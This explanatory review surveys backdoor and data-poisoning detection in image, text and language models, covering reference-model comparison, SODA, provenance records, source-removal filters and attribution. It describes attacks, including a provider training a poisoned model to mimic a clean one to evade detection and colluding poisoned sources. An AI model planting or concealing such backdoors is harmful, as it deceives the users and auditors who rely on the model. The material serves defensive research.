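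In one CIFAR-10 model, the backdoor consisted of pictures of fruit and vegetables added to the class "horse". Inversion produced fruit-like images that the model classified as horses. A clean model wouldn't be expected to give similar outputs for these images, so they increase the distance between the two models. They also give the authority a clue about what the provider planted, which a score alone can't do.

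### Results by dataset and training method

The authority can also ask for adversarial training. At each training step, a program changes every picture slightly in the way that most increases the network's error, and the network learns from the changed pictures. The limit ε = 8/255 means no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. This training usually lowers accuracy, but that hardly matters to the authority because it never deploys the model.

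The table gives J for two datasets. Imagenette consists of ten ImageNet classes, and its poisoned models were trained with pictures from another ImageNet class added to one of the ten. The authority classified each model using the other 27 in its pool as references.

| Pictures compared | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, ε = 4/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Imagenette, ordinary training | Imagenette, ε = 4/255 | Imagenette, ε = 8/255 |
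|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Adversarially altered | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Test | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Training | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random noise | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

Ordinary test images worked at least as well as inverted ones in all six pools, although they include none of the planted images. Training on thousands of extra images evidently also changes how a network scores familiar ones. Even random noise gave a J of 0.64–0.79 on CIFAR-10. Much of the method's strength therefore seems to come from having reference models, whichever images the authority uses.

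With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, test pictures also gave J = 1.00 for a wide residual network and a vision transformer, and 0.86 for ConvNeXt. Inverted pictures gave lower values for all three: 0.86 for the transformer, 0.57 for the wide residual network and 0.21 for ConvNeXt.

Backdoors were harder to detect in face recognition networks. Berta and colleagues trained networks to recognise 100 people and poisoned them by adding pictures of somebody else to one person's class. J was 0.07 with inverted pictures, 0.50 with test pictures and 0.71 with training pictures. They suspect that the lack of adversarial training may explain the poor result for inversion. Inversion may also have done poorly because only one class in 100 had a backdoor, so few inverted pictures could reveal it, and because a stranger's face resembles the target's face more than an apple resembles a horse.

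The authority can choose the best set of pictures for a dataset by trying every set on its own pool. But the 0.71 for faces is the best of five results on the same models, so it probably overstates how well the method would do on new models.

### A provider that imitates a clean model

A provider who knows the method can train the poisoned model to give nearly the same scores as a clean one. To test this, Berta and colleagues first trained a clean model, then started the poisoned model from its weights and trained it with the loss

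α × (classification loss) + (1 − α) × (cosine distance from the clean model's scores)

The second term applies only to the authority's own training pictures, not to the planted ones. A low α makes the model match the clean one more closely, which hides the backdoor better but makes it less reliable. At α = 0.1, the inverted pictures of "horses" looked less like fruit.

Inverted pictures did better than the other sets against this attack, especially at low α. This makes sense because the provider had trained the model to imitate a clean one on ordinary pictures but not on fruit. The authority also didn't have to guess which α the provider had used, since a threshold set on ordinary poisoned models still worked well in most cases.

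A more varied test used 25 clean and 25 poisoned Imagenette models, 15 of which imitated a clean model. The authority's pool had 180 models, including some that did the same kind of imitation. With inverted pictures, J was 0.72, so the method classified 43 of the 50 models correctly. With test pictures, J was only 0.48. Using random pools of 28 models instead of all 180 lowered the average J for inverted pictures only slightly, to 0.68.

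However, the test left out the best-hidden backdoors. The 15 imitating models used α values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and every one had an attack success rate of at least 25%. A provider might accept a lower success rate to reduce the risk of detection. It could also train the backdoored model to imitate the clean model on many unrelated images as well as the authority's data. This might stop the poisoned class from attracting unfamiliar pictures in general, a tendency that probably helps the detector. Berta and colleagues did not try this and acknowledge that a better attack may exist.

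### Links that were already in the data

The reference pool also helps show where a link came from. Suppose a labeller had mislabelled all the green cars in the authority's dataset as frogs. Every clean reference model would learn the same mistake, and so would an honest provider's model. The mistake would add little to the distance between them, so the authority wouldn't blame the provider. Methods that examine only the finished model can't tell whether a link came from the dataset or was planted by the provider.

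The comparison shows the authority only whether the provider's model differs from what its data and recipe would normally produce. It doesn't show whether a link the models share is a genuine feature. A model that relies on water to recognise waterbirds passes as long as the reference models do the same.

Such a difference can also have causes other than a backdoor. A provider might save money by training for fewer passes than agreed, or might follow the instructions carelessly. Berta and colleagues warn that their method could easily flag such a model, but add that the client would want to know about those faults too.

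*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector for language models that also sets its threshold using clean models. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run. Rescaling might not help Berta and colleagues' method, because the cosine distance already ignores the overall size of the scores.

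Building the pool also takes a lot of computation, which Berta and colleagues estimate at about a hundred times that of training one model. The estimate is plausible, because the authority trains 28 models and adversarial training with three alterations per picture takes roughly four times as much computation as ordinary training. The authority can reuse the pool and the threshold as long as the task stays secret, but a provider that recognises the test can deliver a clean model.

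Few other users could apply this method. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) criticise methods that need extra models or the clean training data, because people who download a model often have neither. The authority also couldn't use the method to examine a service built on the provider's private data, because it couldn't train reference models on that data.

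### SODA, EX-RAY and K-Arm on new networks

Berta and colleagues also tested existing detectors on their pools, including SODA, which had made no errors on Sun and colleagues' 21 networks. The table compares J in the two sets of tests, and its first column of results comes from the detection counts on those 21 networks. Berta and colleagues ran EX-RAY only on Imagenette, once with test pictures as its clean examples and once with training pictures.

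| Detector | Sun and colleagues' networks | New pool, ordinary training | New pool, ε = 4/255 | New pool, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| K-Arm, CIFAR-10 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| K-Arm, Imagenette | Not tested | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| EX-RAY with test pictures, Imagenette | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| EX-RAY with training pictures, Imagenette | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

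(The first column covers all six of Sun and colleagues' datasets, none of which was Imagenette.)

The results for K-Arm agree fairly well. Shen and colleagues designed it for small triggers, so its low scores show only that it is unsuited to this task.

EX-RAY did much worse in Berta and colleagues' tests than in earlier ones. *EX-RAY* reports that, on CIFAR-10, it caught all five models with a composite backdoor and flagged four of 20 clean ones, for a J of 0.80. For five models with reflection backdoors, J was 0.85. It also correctly classified all six of Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. The later results may be worse because EX-RAY can judge only a trigger that another scanner has reconstructed, and the scanner may find nothing resembling the added images. The dataset could also explain the difference, because Berta and colleagues didn't run EX-RAY on their CIFAR-10 pools.

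The results conflict most over SODA. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 pool, it flagged only one more poisoned network than clean networks. Berta and colleagues also tested it on networks with a backdoor in all ten classes, where J was 0.14 with ordinary training and 0.21 with the strongest adversarial training. Their own method scored 1.00 on both pools with every set of images except random noise.

### Possible reasons for the conflict over SODA

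Small samples can't explain the conflict. In a pool of 28 models, J values below about 0.3 aren't significantly better than guessing. A J of 0.29 means 18 correct answers, and guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. For a J of 0.36, which means 19 correct answers, the chance is about 4%. SODA's 0.07 and 0.14 are therefore indistinguishable from guessing and from each other. But a detector with a true J above about 0.4 would be unlikely to get only 15 answers right, as SODA did when it scored 0.07.

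Sun and colleagues' result is also hard to explain by luck, although only six of their 21 networks used CIFAR-10. A detector as accurate as SODA was on the ordinary pool would have about a 2% chance of getting all six right.

The two attacks differ in ways that could affect detection. Sun and colleagues relabelled pictures already in the data, while Berta and colleagues added pictures from outside. To classify a green car as a frog, the network must override its evidence for "car", which may distort the connections to "frog" that SODA examines. By contrast, it can learn to classify a fish as a truck without contradicting any other label. On the other hand, the 2,500 added pictures make up a third of the enlarged class, while 30 green cars would be less than 1% of the frogs, so the added pictures might leave more of a trace.

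SODA did fairly well on added pictures in one pool, so the kind of attack can't be the whole explanation. With the strongest adversarial training, J was 0.64, which means SODA flagged at least nine of the 14 poisoned networks. If SODA were equally accurate on both pools, a gap as large as the one between 0.64 and 0.07 would arise only about 4% of the time.

SODA's recommended parameter settings may also have suited the new networks poorly because the training recipe was different, even though Berta and colleagues used the best of those settings. The new ordinary networks averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 88% for Sun and colleagues' clean network with the same architecture. Longer or better training could change the last layer's weights, on which SODA's measurements probably depend.

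Berta and colleagues also tuned the methods they compared to different degrees. They set their own method's threshold on models trained with the same recipe as the suspect. For SCALE-UP, another detector, they chose the threshold that gave the highest J on each pool, but they didn't report doing this for SODA. Abad and colleagues recommend giving every defence the same tuning effort, after finding in more than 3,000 experiments that results vary widely with the dataset, architecture and attack. For example, the defence CBD left average attack success rates below 2% in its developers' tests, but 13–46% with default settings on CIFAR-100, depending on how much of the data was poisoned.

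SODA's reliance on a single unusual class explains only part of the result. With the strongest adversarial training, J fell from 0.64 when one class had a backdoor to 0.21 when all ten did. Both tests used the same clean networks, so if the settings were also the same, the fall means that SODA missed six more poisoned networks, as expected when no normal class is left for comparison. But this can't explain the J values of 0.07 and 0.14 in pools where only one class had a backdoor.

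### A test that would settle it

J alone doesn't show whether SODA missed the poisoned networks or raised false alarms on the clean ones. The two failures point to different causes. Clean networks were trained without planted images of either kind, so if SODA flagged many of them, the type of attack can't be the cause. Both teams have released their code, so publishing the two error rates separately would be an easy first step.

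A full test would need four groups of CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture: clean ones, ones with 30 relabelled green cars, ones with 30 added fish and ones with 2,500 added fish. Fifty networks in each group would be enough to reveal large differences. The experimenters would train every group once with each team's recipe, which makes 400 networks, and set SODA's threshold on separate clean networks from the same recipe. They could then compare the results with these predictions:

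| Possible cause of the conflict | What SODA should do in the test |
|---|---|
| Outside pictures are harder to detect than relabelled ones | Catch the green cars but miss the fish, whether there are 30 or 2,500 |
| The number of planted pictures matters | Catch both groups with 30 pictures but miss the 2,500 fish |
| The recommended parameters fit the new networks poorly | Catch all three backdoors once the threshold fits the recipe |
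| The training recipe hides the backdoor | Catch the backdoors under Sun and colleagues' recipe but miss them under the other, even with a fitted threshold |

There may be more than one cause, in which case the results would combine these patterns. Poisoning one, five and then ten classes in further networks would also show how many abnormal classes SODA can tolerate.

Berta and colleagues haven't tried their method on relabelled pictures, and the same networks would provide a test. The method could well do worse there, because thirty relabelled cars may barely change the network's scores on ordinary test pictures, and inversion might produce some other odd image that the network classifies as a frog before it produces a green car.

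## Using provenance to judge a correlation

Reference models can show that a link came from the dataset and not from the company that trained the model. To find out how the link got into the dataset, a defender needs provenance, the record of where the data came from and who labelled or changed them. Abbasi and colleagues recommend provenance against semantic triggers in particular. Their survey calls for causal analyses such as SODA and for "provenance-based measures" to tell spurious links between attributes and labels from genuine ones. It cites Sun and colleagues' paper for SODA but no method for the provenance-based measures. The phrase could refer to any of these:

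- records of who supplied, labelled and changed each training example;
- tests of whether a correlation holds in the data from every source;
- data attribution, which estimates which training examples produced a given model behaviour.

### Records of who changed what

An attacker and a tired labeller can both leave the same 30 green cars labelled "frog", but the labelling records may differ. If the attacker tampered with finished data, a full history would show 30 labels first entered as "car" and later changed to "frog", perhaps from one account within a few minutes. The tired labeller would have entered "frog" from the start, at scattered times during a shift. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an attacker hired as a labeller could enter false labels from the start, and an honest reviewer could change correct labels by mistake.

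Government guidance now recommends keeping such histories. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies, advises organisations to store training data in a signed database that allows additions but no undetected changes. Whoever revises the data signs the revision, and even permanently cropping or resizing a picture requires a new entry. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate and stops if the check fails.

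The guidance also recommends cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file. They protect against an attack on public image collections, many of which are only lists of web addresses. When the owner of a listed site lets its domain name expire, someone else can buy the name and replace the pictures. The NSA estimates that buying enough domains to poison a collection effectively would cost roughly $1,000, or $60 for some collections. If the curator recorded a hash of each original picture, anyone who downloads a replacement can detect the change.

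If a label was already false when the curator computed a dataset's hash, checking the hash won't reveal it. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* (first published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, October 2025; updated March 2026) warns that such checks only verify data against its source, so they miss anything changed before publication. The guidance, issued jointly by agencies in eight countries, describes tracking every change since a dataset's creation as still under development.

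Signatures have a similar limit. If a green car has a signed label "frog", the signature proves who signed the label and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the label is correct. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposes using cryptographic authentication and provenance instead of algorithms that detect poison. That should stop outsiders from tampering with the data, but a supplier with a valid key can still sign false labels. Abbasi and colleagues likewise note that provenance alone doesn't detect a backdoor that an authorised builder inserted into a signed model.

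Data often pass through several companies, so provenance records need a common format. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 19 members of the Data and Trust Alliance, including IBM, Pfizer and Walmart, wrote a first set of provenance standards, published in July 2024. A committee at the standards body OASIS Open took over the work and planned to cover databases, tables and data pipelines. In May 2026 the committee approved a draft for public review (Kelly, 2026, *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0*). ISO/IEC 5181, an international standard on data provenance, had reached its final draft by July 2026, according to DIN's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026).

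The G7 (2026) published minimum contents for an AI "bill of materials", an inventory of the components used to build a system. TechInformed reports that these contents include the properties of datasets. Such an inventory can show that a model was trained on a certain collection of car pictures, but a defender needs a record for each label to trace 30 labels within that collection.

### Removing one source at a time

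In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) used provenance to filter the training data. They believed they were the first to do so, although *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes a 2008 defence that used the time each example was added to the training set.

The method extends an earlier one called Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), which tests training examples one at a time and rejects those that make the model worse. A single example rarely changes a model much, so Baracaldo and colleagues test all the examples from one source together. The defender needs a trusted set of correctly labelled examples and a provenance feature, such as the device, firmware version or user account that each example came from. The attacker must be unable to forge this feature or to control every source. The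 filter works as follows:

1. Divide the untrusted data into segments, one for each source.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on all of it except one segment.
3. Measure the accuracy of both models on the trusted set.
4. If the model trained without the segment is more accurate, remove that segment permanently.
5. Repeat the comparison for the next segment.

With k sources, this takes about k comparisons, whereas RONI needs at least one for every training example.

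A second version needs no trusted set. It randomly assigns half of each segment to training and half to evaluation. When it judges a source, it leaves that source's examples out of the evaluation set so the source can't influence its own result. This exclusion mattered in a small simulation where the task was to separate numbers into two classes at 0, and poison had moved the model's boundary to 2.84. Removing the poison from the training data brought the boundary back to −0.20. But if the evaluation set still contained poison from the same source, measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the repaired model disagreed with the false labels. With those examples left out of the evaluation set, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%, and the filter correctly removed the source.

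Baracaldo and colleagues tested the version with a trusted set on simulated devices and support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. In one experiment, ten devices were honest and two sent only poison, which lowered accuracy by about 20 points. With 280 trusted examples, filtering recovered almost all of the lost accuracy, but with fewer than 120 it was no better than not filtering. When one device in ten was compromised and each device had sent 50 examples, filtering reduced average accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4%.

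*Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, a follow-up by the same group, addresses some of these problems. Its filter first measures how accuracy changes when it removes data known to be honest. It then flags a source only if removing that source improves accuracy by more than the average of these changes plus one standard deviation. If the changes follow a normal distribution, this rule flags about 16% of honest sources, so a user with many sources would probably want a stricter one.

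The follow-up also shows how two sources can work together against the version without a trusted set. Source A moves the model's boundary with false labels, and source B adds false labels between the true boundary and the new one. In a simulation of this attack, removing A lowered measured accuracy from 89% to 78%, so A looked honest. The follow-up proposes rechecking the remaining sources after each removal, which can raise the number of comparisons from about k to about k². Even without collusion, the version without a trusted set stopped helping once a quarter of the data was poisoned. With 300 trusted examples, the filter still improved accuracy when 70% of the devices were compromised.

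A trusted set is useful only if it is clean. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, cites tests of five defences that compare data with a clean set. All five failed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned, and one did worse than chance after a single poisoned picture among 100. Baracaldo and colleagues' filter may be less sensitive to such poisoning, because one wrong label among 100 changes measured accuracy by only one percentage point. They didn't test this.

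### Why accuracy is the wrong measure for a backdoor

The attackers in these experiments wanted to lower overall accuracy, whereas a backdoor is meant to leave it unchanged. Suppose five suppliers each provide 10,000 of CIFAR-10's training pictures, and supplier A has labelled its green cars "frog". If green cars are as rare in a trusted set of 1,000 pictures as they are in CIFAR-10, the set will probably contain one or none. Removing A's data can therefore improve accuracy on that set by only about 0.1 percentage points. Losing a fifth of the training data would probably lower it by more, so the filter would keep A's data.

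Baracaldo (2018) seems to have made a similar distinction. A summary of the group's work recommends the provenance filter when data has a trusted provenance feature, and activation clustering for detecting backdoors.

The defender could instead measure accuracy on green cars alone. This is consistent with the follow-up paper, which says the choice of measure may depend on the attacker's goals. But the defender would first have to suspect green cars and then collect correctly labelled pictures of them.

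### Thirty green cars from one supplier

It may be simpler to compare the labels themselves. Suppose the five suppliers' data contain 54 green cars:

| Supplier | Green cars | Labelled "frog" | Labelled "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| B, C, D and E together | 24 | 0 | 24 |

The split by supplier rules out ordinary confusion among labellers, which could otherwise explain why 56% of green cars in the merged data are labelled "frog". The 30 false labels are on exactly the 30 cars from supplier A, and there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose 30 of the 54 cars. If the false labels had fallen at random, the chance of getting this table would be less than one in a quadrillion.

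A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to make the same comparison for many attributes. With 1,000 attributes, ten labels and five suppliers, there are 50,000 comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, each result must be rarer than one in a million. The result in the table above easily meets that threshold, as would a perfect split between 12 green cars from A and 12 from the others. But if A had only three and the others two, a perfect split would occur by chance one time in ten. A person or another program must also mark each picture's attributes, such as "green" and "car", without relying on the recorded label.

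Comparing models doesn't require a list of attributes. NCSC-NZ suggests training models on different datasets for the same problem and investigating any whose outputs differ. Here the defender could train a model on the data from B to E and run it on A's pictures. It would probably classify A's green cars as cars, although they are labeled "frog". But a model with 88% accuracy would also misclassify about 1,200 correctly labeled pictures among A's 10,000, and somebody would still have to notice that 30 of the mismatches with the labels involve green cars.

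Either comparison can show that the label of a green car depends on who supplied the picture, but not that A planted a backdoor. One labeller may have handled all of A's cars and made mistakes, or A may be a toy shop that sorts cars by brand. If the attacker changed the labels after the suppliers' data were merged, the labels may not differ between suppliers, and only a record of label changes can help.

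### A shared shortcut and an honest specialist

Comparing sources is useful if genuine links hold everywhere and planted ones hold in only one place. Neither is guaranteed.

Suppose all five suppliers photograph birds in their usual habitats, so that each supplier's photos show water behind 95% of the waterbirds and 5% of the landbirds. The link between water and the label "waterbird" is equally strong in every supplier's data, so it passes the test even though it is spurious. This is the γ = 0 case in Zhou and colleagues' analysis, where the sources don't vary.

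The NSA's advice on data collected from the web has the same weakness. The agency suggests that a developer could trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, because an attacker would then have to poison many sites. This makes an attack harder, but common mistakes appear on many sites too. The rule would also discard a correctly captioned picture that only one site has published.

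Now suppose that an honest supplier knows more than the others. The Waterbirds dataset mislabels three species of landbird as waterbirds. Imagine that four suppliers make this mistake, while the fifth employs ornithologists:

| Supplier | Pictures of these species | Labelled "landbird" | Labelled "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ornithologists | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| The other four together | 24 | 0 | 24 |

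The numbers are the same as for the green cars, so the test flags the ornithologists, the only supplier with correct labels. Baracaldo and colleagues' filter could make the same mistake without a trusted set. It would test the ornithologists' data by measuring accuracy against the other suppliers' labels, so removing the only correct labels for these species could appear to improve the model.

Provenance therefore shows where a link came from, but not whether it is valid. To tell the ornithologists' pictures from the attacker's, a reviewer has to look at them and know what the labels are supposed to mean. The comparison lets the reviewer start with 54 pictures instead of 50,000.

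### Measuring how strongly examples support each other

Many datasets have no record of their sources. Data attribution can still estimate how a model would have behaved without certain training examples. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every backdoor detector needs an assumption. They use attribution to build a detector based on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data.

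They define strength by what one more example does. Let f(z; S) be the model's margin on example z after training on the set S, meaning how far the score for z's recorded label exceeds the highest score for any other label. For a given feature, g(k) is the average margin on examples that have the feature when exactly k other examples with the feature are in the training set. The feature's strength is

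s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Suppose networks trained on 15 green cars labelled "frog" give another such car an average margin of 0.4, and networks trained on 16 give it 0.6. Then s(15) = 0.2. By this measure, a rare breed of dog is a strong feature because each new picture makes the network much better at recognising the breed, while "sky" is a weak one because another picture with sky makes little difference.

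A working backdoor must be fairly strong at some point. The network rarely gives the attacker's answer when trained without planted examples, so g(0) is low, but it usually does when trained on all of them, so g must rise somewhere in between. Khaddaj and colleagues illustrate this with a red square planted in 1% of CIFAR-10's training pictures. The more of these pictures a network was trained on, the higher its margin on other pictures with the square, while its margin on clean pictures hardly changed.

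If the defender already knew the feature, they could measure its strength by training networks with different numbers of examples. To search for an unknown feature, Khaddaj and colleagues use a datamodel, a linear approximation of the whole training process:

E[f(z; S′)] ≈ Σ w_{z,i}, summed over the examples i in S′

S′ is a random subset of the training set, and the weight w_{z,i} estimates how much including example i raises the margin on example z. The weights were fitted to the margins of 100,000 networks, each usually trained on a random half of the data. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, this gives a table of 2.5 billion weights.

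We can use this table to estimate the strength of any feature if we know which group of examples has it. For each example in the group, we take the average weight from the group's members and subtract the average weight from examples outside the group. We then average these differences over the group. If planted pictures raise each other's margins by 0.05 on average and other pictures raise them by 0.001, the estimated strength is 0.049.

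A backdoor should therefore appear as a block of high weights where the rows and columns of the planted examples meet. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the group with the highest estimated strength is exactly the set of examples with the trigger, provided that the datamodel is accurate enough and the trigger is stronger than any other feature of the same size by a wide enough margin. But the number of planted examples is unknown, and an exact search is impractical even for a known number. They use an approximate search instead:

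1. Choose a group size k and start with a random group of that size.
2. Swap one example in the group for one outside it, choosing the swap that most increases the total of the adjusted weights within the group.
3. Stop when no swap helps.
4. Repeat this from 1,000 random starts for each of several group sizes.
5. Score each example by how often it ended up in a final group, counting each appearance as 1/k.
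6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, usually the top 10%, and train a new network on the rest.

The proof covers the exact search, not this approximation, so the evidence for the practical method comes from experiments.

### Results with artificial triggers

Khaddaj and colleagues tested eight settings on CIFAR-10. The planted pictures had false labels in the dirty-label attacks and kept their correct labels in the clean-label attacks. The area under the ROC curve measures how well the final scores separate planted examples from clean ones. The last two columns give accuracy on test pictures with the trigger added, counting the true class as correct.

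| Attack | Share poisoned | Area under the curve | Accuracy with trigger, before | Accuracy with trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | 1.5% | 0.94 | 19.9% | 85.1% |
| Dirty-label | 5% | 0.92 | 12.9% | 83.1% |
| Dirty-label, second version | 1.5% | 0.74 | 49.6% | 84.1% |
| Dirty-label, second version | 5% | 0.80 | 10.7% | 83.7% |
| Clean-label | 1.5% | 0.93 | 75.6% | 83.7% |
| Clean-label | 5% | 0.93 | 41.9% | 84.8% |
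| Clean-label, simpler version | 5% | 0.91 | 71.7% | 84.0% |
| Clean-label, simpler version | 10% | 0.96 | 52.1% | 84.7% |

After filtering, the networks classified pictures with the trigger almost as well as ordinary ones in every setting. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Inverse self-paced learning, a rival method that doesn't use datamodels, did slightly better on both measures in the first six settings. In the last two, it was still better on ordinary pictures but worse on pictures with the trigger, where its accuracy was only 71.3% with 10% poison. Activation clustering left the dirty-label backdoors almost intact.

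The filter discards many clean pictures. When 1.5% of the data was poisoned, it removed 5,000 pictures, but only about 750 were planted, so at least 4,250 of those removed were clean. The filter always removes a fixed share of the data, so by itself it doesn't show whether there was an attack.

Khaddaj and colleagues could also explain one poor result only by examining the planted pictures, which a defender couldn't do. In the first dirty-label attack at 5%, each network trained on half of the dataset, and that half contained so many planted pictures that adding more had no effect. The trigger's strength was therefore essentially zero, even though the backdoor worked well. Estimated strength separated the pictures known to be planted from clean ones with an area under the ROC curve of only 0.61. Training each network on 30% of the data raised this to 0.99. A defender could try several fractions,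 but each would require training another large set of networks.

### Rare natural groups

All eight settings used artificial triggers, so the results don't show whether the method would find a natural one such as green cars. A trigger's rarity helps in one way, because fewer examples account for the whole effect. If 30 green cars change the network's answer completely, each contributes on average 25 times as much as each of 750 stickers with the same total effect.

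But rare natural groups have the same advantage, and a large dataset contains many of them. Khaddaj and colleagues' own example of a strong feature, the rare dog breed, is a genuine feature. If CIFAR-10 had 30 pictures of ostriches, they might support each other as strongly as the green cars do, because little else in the class "bird" looks like an ostrich. Several near-identical photographs of one unusual truck could do the same. The method would give both groups high scores, and removing them would make the network worse at recognising ostriches and that truck.

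They accept this consequence of their assumption. They argue that any feature stronger than the planted trigger would make a more effective trigger, so a defender has no reason to prefer the planted one. That is reasonable if the aim is to find anything an attacker could exploit, but it doesn't help a defender who wants to remove planted correlations and keep genuine ones.

Correctly labelled examples can also hide the trigger. A feature is defined only by the picture, so in the five-supplier data "green car" covers all 54 cars, including the 24 labelled "car". Those 24 weaken the feature because they train the network to give the correct label. The backdoor might then work less well, but it would also be harder to detect by looking for strong features.

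### Tracing an attack after it happens

Attribution is easier if the defender already has a suspicious prediction. Suppose a driver reports that a network classified a green car as a frog. The defender can then search for the training examples responsible for that prediction, rather than for an unknown feature.

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for tracing a wrong prediction to the training examples responsible. It groups the training examples by their effect on the network's weights, then estimates whether the network would still make the mistake without each group. If it would, the method rules that group out. It then divides the remaining examples and repeats the test until it can rule out no more. To avoid a full retraining each time, it approximates removing a group by training the existing network a little further. Shan and colleagues tested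 it on dirty-label and clean-label attacks against image and malware classifiers.

For the green car, the remaining examples should include the 30 mislabelled cars. They might also include some green frogs, since these also teach the network that green is evidence for "frog". Wrong answers can also occur without an attack. If a network calls a dog with a tennis ball a "tennis ball", tracing the answer would probably lead to ordinary, correctly labelled pictures of tennis balls.

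*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) differentiates through the training run to calculate how changing the training data would change a prediction. This avoids training thousands of networks on random subsets of the data, so it could reduce the computation needed to find influential training examples. But an accurate list of those examples would still include genuine evidence as well as poison.

Confirmed planted examples can help an investigator find the rest. *SAGE* uses a small set of verified examples, some clean and some poisoned, to judge the remaining data by similarity. This could work well for green cars, which look alike, but it would be less useful against an attacker who also planted a second, different trigger. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* raises this objection to learning from known poison in general, because future poison need not resemble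 the poison the defender has already seen.

Tracing is more useful when the dataset has good records. Attribution might connect a wrong answer to 30 pictures, and the records might show that all 30 came from supplier A and that one account changed their labels on the same evening. The defender could then check everything else that account had changed, including labels connected with triggers nobody has reported yet.

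## Semantic triggers in language and image-text models

Most of the methods described so far examine image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, so a defender can check each label in turn. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each label, and SODA, which Sun and colleagues tested only on images, compares each class with the others. A language model that writes free text has no such list. Its trigger might be a topic, a writing style or a fact about the situation, such as the year, and the planted behaviour might be a hostile tone or insecure program code.

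Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda AI*, describe such behaviour as a shift in probability:

Δ = P(M(x) ∈ A | x contains the concept) − P(M(x) ∈ A | x does not contain it)

Here M(x) is the model's answer to the prompt x, and A is a set of answers, such as all hostile ones. For the green-car network, A contains only the answer "frog". For free text, the defender has to choose A from more possible sets than anyone could list. A large Δ isn't suspicious in itself, because a model should mention side effects far more often when asked about medicines than when asked about cars.

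Papers on text use "semantic" in several ways. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts semantic triggers, such as any mention of a certain politician, with "syntactic" ones, which are particular words. Other papers count sentence structures and biblical style as semantic. Style triggers usually fail Sun and colleagues' second condition, because an attacker usually has to rewrite the text to use them. A topic trigger can meet both conditions, because an ordinary user who asks about the politician sets off the backdoor without knowing it.

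### Words that predict a label too well

Text classifiers still have a list of labels, and their inputs divide naturally into words. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, therefore look for poison by counting how often each word appears with each label. For a word a and a label y, they compute

z = (p̂(y | a) − p(y)) / √(p(y)(1 − p(y)) / n)

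where n is the number of training texts that contain the word, p̂(y | a) is the share of those texts with label y, and p(y) is the share of all texts with that label. Suppose half of a set of film reviews are negative. A word that appears in 100 reviews, 90 of them negative, gets a z of 8. A meaningless word that an attacker has inserted in 10,000 reviews, all labelled negative, gets 100.

The filter scores grammatical structures in the same way. It first removes every text that contains a structure whose z is at least about 18 standard deviations from the average, then every text that contains a word that extreme. The filter needs the training data and a decision about which kinds of feature to count, but it doesn't need a clean set or a trained model.

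He and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data in each test. The table gives results for film reviews and news articles. The last column shows how often a clean model gave the attacker's label to the same triggered texts.

| Data and trigger | Poison missed | Clean texts removed | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, rare words | 0.0% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
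| Reviews, inserted sentence | 0.0% | 25.3% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Reviews, sentence structure | 0.5% | 26.5% | 95.9% | 29.7% | 16.9% |
| News, rare words | 0.0% | 37.6% | 99.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| News, inserted sentence | 0.0% | 16.6% | 99.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| News, sentence structure | 7.2% | 32.1% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 4.1% |

The filter removed almost all poisoned texts when the trigger was an inserted word or sentence. When the trigger was a sentence structure, it missed about 1,600 poisoned articles in the news data, enough to keep the backdoor intact. It also discarded an average of 22% of the clean texts across the study's four datasets, although this hardly changed clean accuracy. The text version of spectral signatures did much worse, missing more than half of the poison in every test.

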